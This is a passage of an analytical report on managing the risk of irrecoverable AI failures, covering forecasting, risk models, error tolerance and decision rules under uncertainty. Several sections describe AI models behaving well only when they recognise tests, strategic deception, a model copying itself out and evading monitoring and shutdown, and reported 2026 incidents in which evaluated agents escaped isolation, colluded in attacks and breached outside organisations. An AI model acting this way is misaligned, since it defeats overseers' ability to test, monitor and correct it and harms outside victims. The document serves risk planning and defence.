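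Ord and colleagues report that the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test forecast a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was about twice the top of that range, because the range allowed for uncertainty about the reactions in the model but not for the chance that the model had left one out. Nielsen points out that physicists had correctly calculated in 1946 that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Outstanding scientists made both predictions, so the forecasters' ability isn't enough reason to trust a forecast when the risk is irrecoverable.

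One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean the real risk is lower than estimated. This is true for moderate risks, but when the estimated risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. Another objection is that, by this argument, we could never do anything, since nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

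Nobody knows what P(*D* | flawed) should be. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their own example, and get a total of about 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000. The total can't be trusted if one of the formula's main inputs is a guess. The formula is more useful for showing which efforts would reduce the risk.

A flaw in one argument for a prediction is less likely to matter if several independent arguments support the prediction. For example, the main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would decay quickly, that any which didn't decay would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. The arguments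 share some physics, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

The other way is to add error tolerance, which lowers the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the example above, safeguards that cut this chance from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the total risk about a hundredfold, to one in ten million.

A safety argument is probably much more likely to be flawed for AI than for the collider. Physicists could start from theories that had passed many experimental tests, but AI developers train models on data without designing the internal parts, so they have no blueprint from which to derive what a model will do. If a safety argument for an AI system has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster if it is flawed is again 1%, the total risk is at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the argument concludes.

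### The record of AI forecasts

Tests and arguments about a model also take time, and planners often have to make decisions about a model that doesn't exist yet, which requires forecasting what AI will be able to do.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. They included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, who have excellent general forecasting records. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given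 this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The four results alone are limited evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen and faster progress in general would make all four results more likely. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

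Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about clean energy, so it would be a mistake to expect every technology to arrive earlier than forecast. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Forecasts one year ahead have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

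| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
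| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but the forecasts of real-world effects were much worse. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. One result doesn't prove that 30% was wrong, but Epoch AI read the forecasters' written reasons and found that many had underestimated how much a model could help someone without expert training.

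Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. For irrecoverable failures, there is no series of past events to extrapolate from. A rule that assumes nothing will change does well in forecasting tournaments, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat it. But someone following that rule would forecast no catastrophe every year, so they would fail to predict one that did happen.

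In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their views on the long-term risk of catastrophe. Accurate forecasters were on both sides of the disagreement, so a planner can't settle it by following those with the best scores.

Even a good trend becomes hard to extend once models can complete most of the tasks in a test. METR, the organisation that created RE-Bench, also estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This estimate requires tasks on which the model often fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a test suite take 20 hours and a new model completes 90% of them. The length it can complete half the time might be 40 hours or 400, and the results wouldn't show which. Building longer tasks would help, but it requires finding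 skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

### Turning capabilities into risks

A forecast that an AI model will be good at hacking is not enough to tell how likely it is to cause a disaster. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model. To build one, people map the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how bad the harm would be.

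Engineers have several standard tools for predicting failures. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from an initial event. A Bayesian network shows how one step changes the probability of another. Where data are missing, engineers can ask experts for estimates in a structured way. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from the plausible range for each step, which gives a range of results instead of one falsely precise number.

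As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance in a year that a model makes a competent attempt to copy itself out of its developer's network, a 10% chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 20% chance that nobody can then shut down the copies. If these are independent, the yearly risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%. But a model competent enough to make the attempt is probably also better at avoiding detection and shutdown. If the last two probabilities are 50% and 60% when it tries, the risk is 1.5%, fifteen times as high. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

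Putting a number on each step is useful even when the numbers are rough, because it makes people state which step they are relying on. A critic who thinks monitoring would miss half of all attempts can change that figure and see how much it affects the overall risk. If people say only that the overall risk is "low", a critic has no individual estimates to check.

The main weakness of a risk model, as with the Castle Bravo forecast, is that it covers only the routes to disaster that somebody thought to include. Touzet and colleagues found that public scenarios for AI usually deal with one type of risk, such as cyberattacks, and don't follow the whole chain from danger to harm. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have the same weakness because they can't address a route that nobody has modelled.

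The five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared, including nuclear power and aviation, use probabilities but also demand firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues would like the same for AI but acknowledge that the opacity of current models is an obstacle. They therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

### Models that recognise a test

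Some of the numbers in a risk model have to come from experiments on AI systems. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. For ordinary software, meeting this condition is a matter of choosing the right inputs. But an AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently simply because it recognises it.

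The 3/*n* rule shows how much this could weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a developer runs three million trials without a failure, but the model recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that case rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises 99.99% of the trials, 300 are left and the bound is 1%. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no upper bound on that rate.

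The developer doesn't know which of these cases applies and can't find out by running more tests of the same kind. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without signs of a test helps only partly, because the model may detect clues that it is being tested which the developer hasn't noticed.

Evidence about whether models have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and the ability to reason and act on it, is still poor. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including situational awareness, that could contribute to losing control of an AI. They judged situational awareness "weakly implausible" because the best-designed study found evidence against it. Two other studies found evidence for it but couldn't distinguish real self-knowledge from facts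 the model had memorised. The judgement also depended heavily on how strictly the reviewers scored the studies, and generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

This offers little reassurance to someone planning to release a new model. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and recognising a test is only part of the property the reviewers assessed. A model might identify an imaginary company's name in a test as unrealistic while having little information about itself.

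For the other seven properties, the evidence weakly suggested a danger or was too conflicting to judge. Three authors independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, including several demonstrations of models pretending to share their developers' aims. But it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern that the artificial prompts suggested. The two available studies gave conflicting evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves without help.

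The review concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. It states that the phrase is not an estimate of probability, so a planner can't read it as "unlikely" or put it into the formula for flawed arguments as a number. The review also left out cases in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI, so it provides little information about the slower routes to disaster that Kasirzadeh describes.

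No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to do much better for the most dangerous properties, since they can't release a model into the world to find out whether it would escape and resist being shut down. The transfer problem therefore limits how good the evidence can get before such an event happens.

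### What prediction does well

To decide which dangers to work on first, planners only need to put them in roughly the right order, and the order can be right even when the probability estimates are far off. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of one kind of accident and a 0.01% chance of another that would do the same harm. If the first estimate is ten times too high and the second ten times too low, the true figures are 1% and 0.1%, and the developer was still right to deal with the first accident before the second.

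Prediction is also good at finding fairly common failures that people know how to look for. Detecting these takes far fewer trials than ruling out tiny risks. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks, 3,000 representative trials have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers could often predict software reliability accurately when the target was modest and the tests resembled real use.

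A risk model can also be useful before anyone can check its forecast of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether it correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. If a developer's model predicts that AI agents will cause two minor security breaches a year and they cause nine, something in the model is wrong, and the developer can look for the missing cause while the failures are still recoverable. A correct forecast of minor breaches would be weaker evidence that the model is right about catastrophe, because a catastrophe might have a cause that none of the breaches share.

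## How error tolerance is built and when it fails

A forecast covers only the causes of failure that somebody has thought of, so engineers also build things to survive unforeseen ones. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety literature into four groups: inherently less dangerous designs, reserves of strength, ways of failing safely, and procedures for operators.

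*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains why engineers use some of these measures even when the calculated probability of an accident seems too low to justify them. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the probabilities, as in roulette, and of uncertainty when they don't. Almost no real decision is like roulette, because even a well-measured failure rate may not apply in a new setting.

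### Removing the danger

An engineer's first choice is to remove the hazard. A workshop that cleans its parts with water can't have a solvent fire, however careless its staff are. If the hazard has to stay, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International recommends passive protection next, such as fire insulation, which works without anyone switching it on but can fall off. Active devices, such as automatic water sprays, come third and may break down. The last resort is instructing an operator to turn on the water. The magazine complains that some companies follow this list in reverse order, because writing another instruction is cheaper than buying equipment, and buying equipment is cheaper than redesigning a plant.

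AI developers also tend to work from the lower end of the list, only partly because of cost. The safest model is one that lacks the dangerous ability. For example, a model that can only read X-rays can't break into a bank. But customers want models that can do almost anything, and a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Developers therefore keep the ability and add active protection, such as filters that block high-risk requests, and procedures, such as terms of use.

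### Strength in reserve

A safety factor multiplies the load that engineers expect. If they expect the heaviest load on a bridge to be 100 tonnes and the factor is 2, they design the bridge to carry 200 tonnes. A safety margin adds a fixed amount instead, like the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. According to Hansson, the earliest recorded use of the term "safety factor" is from 1858, and in the 1860s a German railway engineer, Wöhler, recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

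Standard accounts give five reasons for the reserve. The load may be heavier than expected, or the material weaker. The theory of how the structure fails may be inaccurate, or the structure may fail in a way nobody knows about. Somebody may also make a mistake.

Engineers rarely have enough data about extreme cases to deal with the first two by calculating probabilities. Suppose the heaviest load on a bridge each year averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 20. Two common distributions, the gamma and the lognormal, fit this description about equally well, and both give a 15% or 16% chance of a load above 120 tonnes. But for a load above 250 tonnes, the gamma gives a chance of one in 43 million and the lognormal one in 870,000, which is about fifty times as high. A few decades of records couldn't show which figure is right.

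The last three reasons concern errors in the theory or in how people apply it. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

Engineers have nevertheless been replacing safety factors with calculated probabilities in many fields. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compared the two methods and concluded that they complement each other. Calculated probabilities are useful for setting priorities and for estimating how much a safety measure helps, but most applications involve too much uncertainty for them to give an objective chance of failure. Safety factors are indispensable against dangers that nobody can give a meaningful probability.

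A safety factor is only a rule of thumb. Clausen and Cantwell argue in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that such rules are methods for making decisions and don't define which decision is right. People use them partly because they are simple and partly because they can't or won't put off the decision. A safety factor's success in bridge building is therefore no evidence that the same factor will work for something else.

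A safety factor for AI is also hard to define. Engineers measure both the load on a bridge and its strength in tonnes, but nobody has a unit that covers both a model's ability to cause harm and a safeguard's ability to stop it. Calling a safeguard "twice as strong as necessary" therefore has no clear meaning.

### Layers that fail together

The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Because people believed it was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. It sank in April 1912, and about 1,500 people died.

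Hansson imagines a modern shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. In the earlier example of a flawed safety argument, allowing for a mistake made the total risk 10,000 times as high as calculated. If the same were true of this ship, the lifeboats would cost about $100,000 per life saved, which most people would consider good value.

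Nuclear engineers call the use of several successive safeguards "defence in depth". The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, presents it as a way to ensure that no single human error or equipment failure harms the public. Hansson describes Sweden's plan to seal nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. By the usual calculations, Sweden wouldn't need all of these barriers, but if the copper fails for a reason the calculations left out, the clay may still hold the waste.

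Layered safeguards work well when they fail independently. If a developer has three safeguards that each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or one time in 1,000. If there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw that defeats all three at once, the chance that everything fails rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is about 51 times as high.

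| Safeguards, each failing one time in ten | Chance that all fail if independent | With a 1% chance of a common cause | With a 5% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Four | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If there is a 5% chance that a common cause defeats every safeguard, adding a fourth safeguard makes almost no difference. Halving that chance would reduce the total chance that all three existing safeguards fail from 5.1% to 2.6%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore often stop adding safeguards and look for weaknesses that the existing ones share.

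Only testing the safeguards together can reveal a common cause of failure, because each one tested alone could still fail about as often as expected. If all three fail together 5.1% of the time, 100 realistic drills of the whole system have a 99.5% chance of showing at least one complete failure. A common cause that occurs once in 10,000 times would take tens of thousands of drills to find, and the drills would have to include whatever triggers it.

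An AI developer's safeguards can fail together because one team configured them all, or because they run on one network that a single stolen password opens. AI models used to monitor other models may share their blind spots. Unlike wind acting on a bridge, a capable model trying to get around its safeguards might look for a flaw that defeats them all. The 5% in the table would then depend on the model's ability, and would probably rise with each new version.

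Failures with a common cause can defeat safeguards even in an industry that plans for them. On 9 June 1985, one of the main feedwater pumps at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio stopped. According to an account in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, twelve separate equipment malfunctions occurred over the next twenty minutes, several with common causes, and the operators also made mistakes. Both the main and auxiliary feedwater systems stopped, and the operators couldn't restart them from the control room.

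Additional safeguards can also create new dangers. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, point out that each new safety device in a nuclear plant interacts with other parts, sometimes in ways that threaten safety. Safeguards can also make people less careful. Hansson notes that some drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Similarly, an engineer who knows that an automatic filter has checked an AI agent's work may read it less carefully, so adding the filter can weaken the human review.

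### Stopping safely and recovering

A dead man's handle stops a train unless the driver keeps holding it. If the driver falls asleep, the train stops without the device having to detect what has gone wrong. Steam boilers have a valve that releases steam when the pressure gets too high, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically in critical situations.

A developer could apply the same idea by giving an AI agent permissions that expire every hour unless a person renews them. If everyone responsible is asleep or has failed to notice a problem, the agent stops. This works better than an alarm when nobody knows what to watch for, though people who renew permissions all day may soon do it without checking the agent.

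The method also needs a state that is safe to fail into. Stopping a train is usually safe, but shutting off an aircraft's engines in mid-air is not. Most organisations that use AI can currently go without it for a day, so switching it off is usually safe. If a hospital or power grid came to depend on a model, switching the model off could be dangerous. Organisations that want to keep shutdown as a safeguard therefore need another way of doing the work.

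Recovery is the last layer, and it includes lifeboats, fire brigades, backups and insurance. It requires people who can act, working equipment and a way to reach the damage. A repair can destroy one of these, as when a software update cut Viking 1's radio link. Hansson says of the *Titanic* that better protection early on does not justify weaker protection later.

### Learning from mistakes that people survive

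How much error tolerance to build, and where, depends on which mistakes people can withstand. Collingridge judged a decision made in ignorance by whether people could find a mistake quickly, correct it easily and lose little in the meantime.

He believed that people could judge a technology's flexibility by looking at the technology itself, without predicting what would happen to it. Genus and Stirling list his four warning signs of inflexibility: a long wait before the technology works, large units, high capital costs, and dependence on special infrastructure. He found these in high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI fits them only in part. A large data centre has all four, but the developer can replace the model running in it within days.

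Collingridge also described a trap for planners who rely on forecasts, which he called the hedging circle. An electricity company expects demand to grow, so it builds more power stations just in case. Customers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity. The forecast then looks correct, and building more power stations again seems safer than investing in efficiency. The planners never discover their mistake, because the extra supply raised demand to match the forecast.

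Croy doubts that anyone can judge flexibility from the technology alone. People develop technologies for a purpose, and they may reasonably accept less flexibility when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He adds that someone in total ignorance would have no reason to prefer the flexible option and might as well choose at random. This second claim is too strong, because even someone who knows nothing about which mistakes will happen has some reason to prefer being able to correct them, provided that this requires little sacrifice.

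In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for learning from mistakes. He compared anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent errors, with resilience, in which many people try things, make mistakes and learn how to recover. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience and dismissed much government regulation as an attempt to have "trial without error".

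*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, sets out his reasoning. Wildavsky held that nobody can be certain of an action's effects, and that the same things tend to bring both safety and harm, so preventing the harm can also prevent the safety. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", by which a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, some companies go bankrupt, and others learn from their failure. He favored anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he recommended more resilience and less anticipation.

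Short agrees that people must take some risks to become safer but thinks Wildavsky exaggerates. Many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists discovered, often because governments had set up the monitoring in advance. Wildavsky also counts total benefits and harms, which is little comfort to people who suffer from someone else's errors. And he assumes that companies' short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that leads to safety, but researchers have often failed to confirm this.

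Short's most important objection here is that the natural world may be approaching a point where it can't recover from the damage. Learning by mistakes wouldn't help then, and the rule of sacrifice would fail too, because it only works if the whole outlives its parts. If one company's failure could destroy everything, the rule gives no reason to let companies take that risk.

Wildavsky knew there were exceptions. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, considered a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. They wrote that people would then need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". The book also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms.

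This makes advanced AI a hard case for his rule. People predict it poorly and disagree about what to do, so neither of his conditions for anticipation is met, and under his rule they should rely on resilience. But he makes an exception when failure could be irrecoverable, as it could be with advanced AI. The rule and the exception are compatible if people use trial and error for failures they can survive and prevention for those they can't, though they would still need to forecast which failures they could survive.

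### What a developer can take back

A developer can keep mistakes with a model correctable by releasing it in stages, limiting who has access or what it can do, and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. Collingridge's tests show where each of these measures works.

In a staged release, the first small group of users may not find the problems. If a fault appears on average once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Keeping access limited for longer also limits the damage for longer, but the developer learns less from ordinary use.

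A developer can withdraw a model quickly and cheaply only if it runs the model on its own machines and customers can easily switch to another. Collingridge's advice to keep several options open therefore applies to customers as much as to developers. If customers regularly test a second supplier's model, fewer of them will object when the first supplier withdraws a dangerous one, which makes withdrawal easier.

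Staged release protects nobody while a model is still inside the company, where developers test its most dangerous abilities.

### Three failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. As a safeguard, the agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

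The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible. Recovery was possible because the victim was a separate organisation that could raise the alarm, and because OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew. The number of agents that joined in is a reason to doubt that AI systems will keep each other in check, since hundreds of agents that can communicate don't count as hundreds of independent safeguards.

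At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Human error in setting up the tests had broken the boundary between them and the outside world. Because the fault lay in the tests, it was a common cause that could affect several different models. The disclosure came more than three months after the first evaluation, although the company must have learned of the problem somewhat earlier. The damage was limited and of a familiar kind. In one case harmful software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and security teams have long experience of cleaning up infected computers.

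Of the incidents whose start and discovery dates are both public, the one that took longest to discover involved Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. The limits on the agents' access had failed, and so had the monitoring that should have detected the failure within hours or days. The incident remained recoverable because the portal and the agency behind it were still working, so there was someone to inform and someone to tighten security.

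A delay matters more when the harm grows faster. If the number of affected computers doubled every week, it would grow about 2.4-fold in nine days and roughly 400-fold in two months. None of these incidents grew like that, so even slow detection was good enough. A model that could copy itself and spread would leave much less time.

In each of the three incidents, the early safeguards failed and recovery depended on later ones, including organisations that the developers didn't control. The recoveries therefore don't show that the safeguards worked, though they do show that developers can make serious mistakes with frontier models and survive them. They provide little evidence about a failure that also disables the people and institutions that would have to respond.

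### Society's capacity to absorb harm

Companies' plans for frontier AI concentrate on preventing harm. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Mengesha argues that these plans neglect how organisations should respond together when prevention fails. Even a safeguard that stops 99% of incidents lets through ten in every 1,000. Mengesha doesn't want less prevention and accepts that it still matters most for existential risks, but thinks extra effort may achieve more if it goes into preparing a response.

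The leading companies specify in their policies which test results should lead to stricter safeguards. But each company's triggers apply only within that company, and mostly to one type of danger at a time. Mengesha gives examples that fall between these triggers, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. The people who need to cooperate in such a crisis might be discussing it for the first time.

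Other fields have arranged some of this in advance. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The IAEA has a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so that people don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of each type of critical infrastructure. These arrangements grew out of decades of experience, including accidents. Mengesha thinks we may not be able to develop them that way for AI, because the harms could be larger and the time to respond shorter.

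Mengesha therefore proposes a public register of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also have to put up money that it would lose if it didn't follow its plan, to discourage empty promises.

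Four days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. If every developer had already agreed to check its running agents within hours of such a report, OpenAI might have found out several days sooner.

Companies have little reason to build this capacity on their own. Everyone benefits when society recovers quickly, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Firm commitments also take away managers' freedom to decide later, and false alarms make people less willing to respond to the next one. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

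Like forecasts, a register would be limited to scenarios that someone has imagined. Drills could still reveal general problems, such as two agencies that each expect the other to take charge, and fixing these would help in other emergencies. The threat of losing money is less useful against the worst outcomes, because a company that expects nobody to be left to collect the money has no financial reason to keep its promise.

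The register would probably be most useful in a case like the escaped model that can't improve itself. People would still have time to find and shut down the copies, but the developer could not do this alone. Cloud providers would have to search their own machines, and governments would have to reach computers in other countries. If they first had to agree on who should do what, the failure might become irrecoverable before they acted.

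## Decision rules for when probabilities are unreliable

A developer may know that a new model could be dangerous and have a rough idea of how well its safeguards would work, but have no reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a plan in this situation. Different rules can lead to different plans, even when the people using them agree on all the facts.

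Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone now, release it in stages, or halt. The table below uses invented payoffs. Regret is the difference between a plan's payoff and the payoff of the best available plan in the same circumstances.

| Plan | Payoff if the model is safe | Payoff if it is dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1000 | −1000 | 1000 |
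| Staged release | 80 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The usual rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected value. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value is 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, or 100 − 1100*p*, for releasing now, 80 − 140*p* for a staged release, and 0 for halting. Releasing now is therefore best when *p* is below about 2.1%, staging from there up to about 57%, and halting above that.

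The maximin rule is to choose the plan whose worst payoff is highest. Here the developer would halt, because a worst payoff of 0 is better than −60 or −1000.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's payoff and the best payoff available in hindsight. Halting misses a payoff of 100 if the model is safe, while staging the release loses 60 compared with halting if the model is dangerous. The rule therefore favours staging, because its worst-case regret is smaller.

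| Rule | Choice in this example | What the planner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Depends on *p* | A probability for each possibility, and payoffs on a numerical scale |
| Maximin | Halt | The order of the outcomes from best to worst |
| Minimax regret | Staged release | Payoffs on a numerical scale |

### What each rule overlooks

An expected-value calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. If the loss from a disaster were a million instead of 1000, releasing now would be best only if the probability of disaster were below about 0.002%. A planner who is unsure of both the loss and the probability could defend almost any choice.

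Maximin avoids this problem by ignoring a lot of information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin ranks the first option higher because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. Similarly, under maximin the developer would halt even if a staged release of a safe model were worth a million.

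Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account, but adding a plan that the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the developer could also halt and spend heavily on defences against models of this kind. This plan would be worth −120 if the model is safe, because the money would be wasted, and 50 if it is dangerous. Adding it raises the largest regret from staging to 110, while the largest regret from halting stays at 100. The rule therefore now selects halting, even though it rejects the new plan, which has a largest regret of 220.

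This breaks the condition that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) describes this condition as perhaps the most central in the theory of choice. In the example, halting is acceptable only while the expensive plan is also available.

Minimax regret doesn't require a probability that the model is dangerous, but choosing a staged release still depends on predicting how well it would contain the damage. If a dangerous model could cause a loss of 150 during the staged release, instead of 60, halting would minimize the maximum regret.

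Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different conclusions about which act is the cautious one. In an example by Hansson, a philosopher of engineering safety, a lake seems to be dying and nobody is sure why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake could also recover without treatment or die despite it. The chemical would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst possible outcome is therefore −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. Treating the lake is the minimax regret choice, because the largest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits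 people give up.

People may focus on the worst case for different reasons. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes a dislike of unknown probabilities from the view that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known, and argues that the second is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. If AI planners are cautious only because they don't know the probability of disaster, a reliable estimate of 1% would remove their reason for caution. If they also give extra weight to disaster, they might still choose a staged release at 1%.

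### Using a range of probabilities

Planners usually know something about the probability, even if they can't agree on one number. A developer's advisers might all accept that the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 10%.

Stewart describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's approach to such a range, which is to keep every option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in it. Some decision theorists then use a more cautious rule to choose among the remaining options. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, releasing now and staging both remain, because each is best for some probability in the range. Halting is ruled out because it is best only above 57%. Applying maximin to these two then selects staging. If some advisers thought the chance of danger might be 60%, halting would also remain, and maximin would select it.

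This approach first weighs benefits against risks, then applies maximin to the options that remain. This prevents maximin from selecting an option that no reasonable estimate supports. But the choice then depends heavily on who counts as a reasonable adviser, since one extreme estimate can return a rejected option to consideration.

Minimax regret can also use a range of probabilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a doctor who must either watch a patient or treat them aggressively. Suppose a healthy, untreated patient has a welfare of 1, an ill, untreated patient has 0, and treatment always cures the illness but leaves welfare at 0.9 because of side effects. A doctor who knew the chance of illness should treat if it was above 10%. If the doctor knows only that the chance is between 2% and 30%, the largest regret is 0.2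 from watching (0.3 − 0.1) and 0.08 from treating (0.1 − 0.02), so the doctor should treat.

In general, the doctor can compare the middle of the range with the probability at which the choice changes. The same method works for choosing between an immediate and a staged release, where the choice changes at 2.1%. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the middle is about 5%, which favours staging. If the top of the range were 3%, the middle would be about 1.6%, which favours releasing now. The choice therefore depends heavily on the top of the range, which may also be the hardest number to defend for irrecoverable failure.

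### Possibilities that nobody has listed

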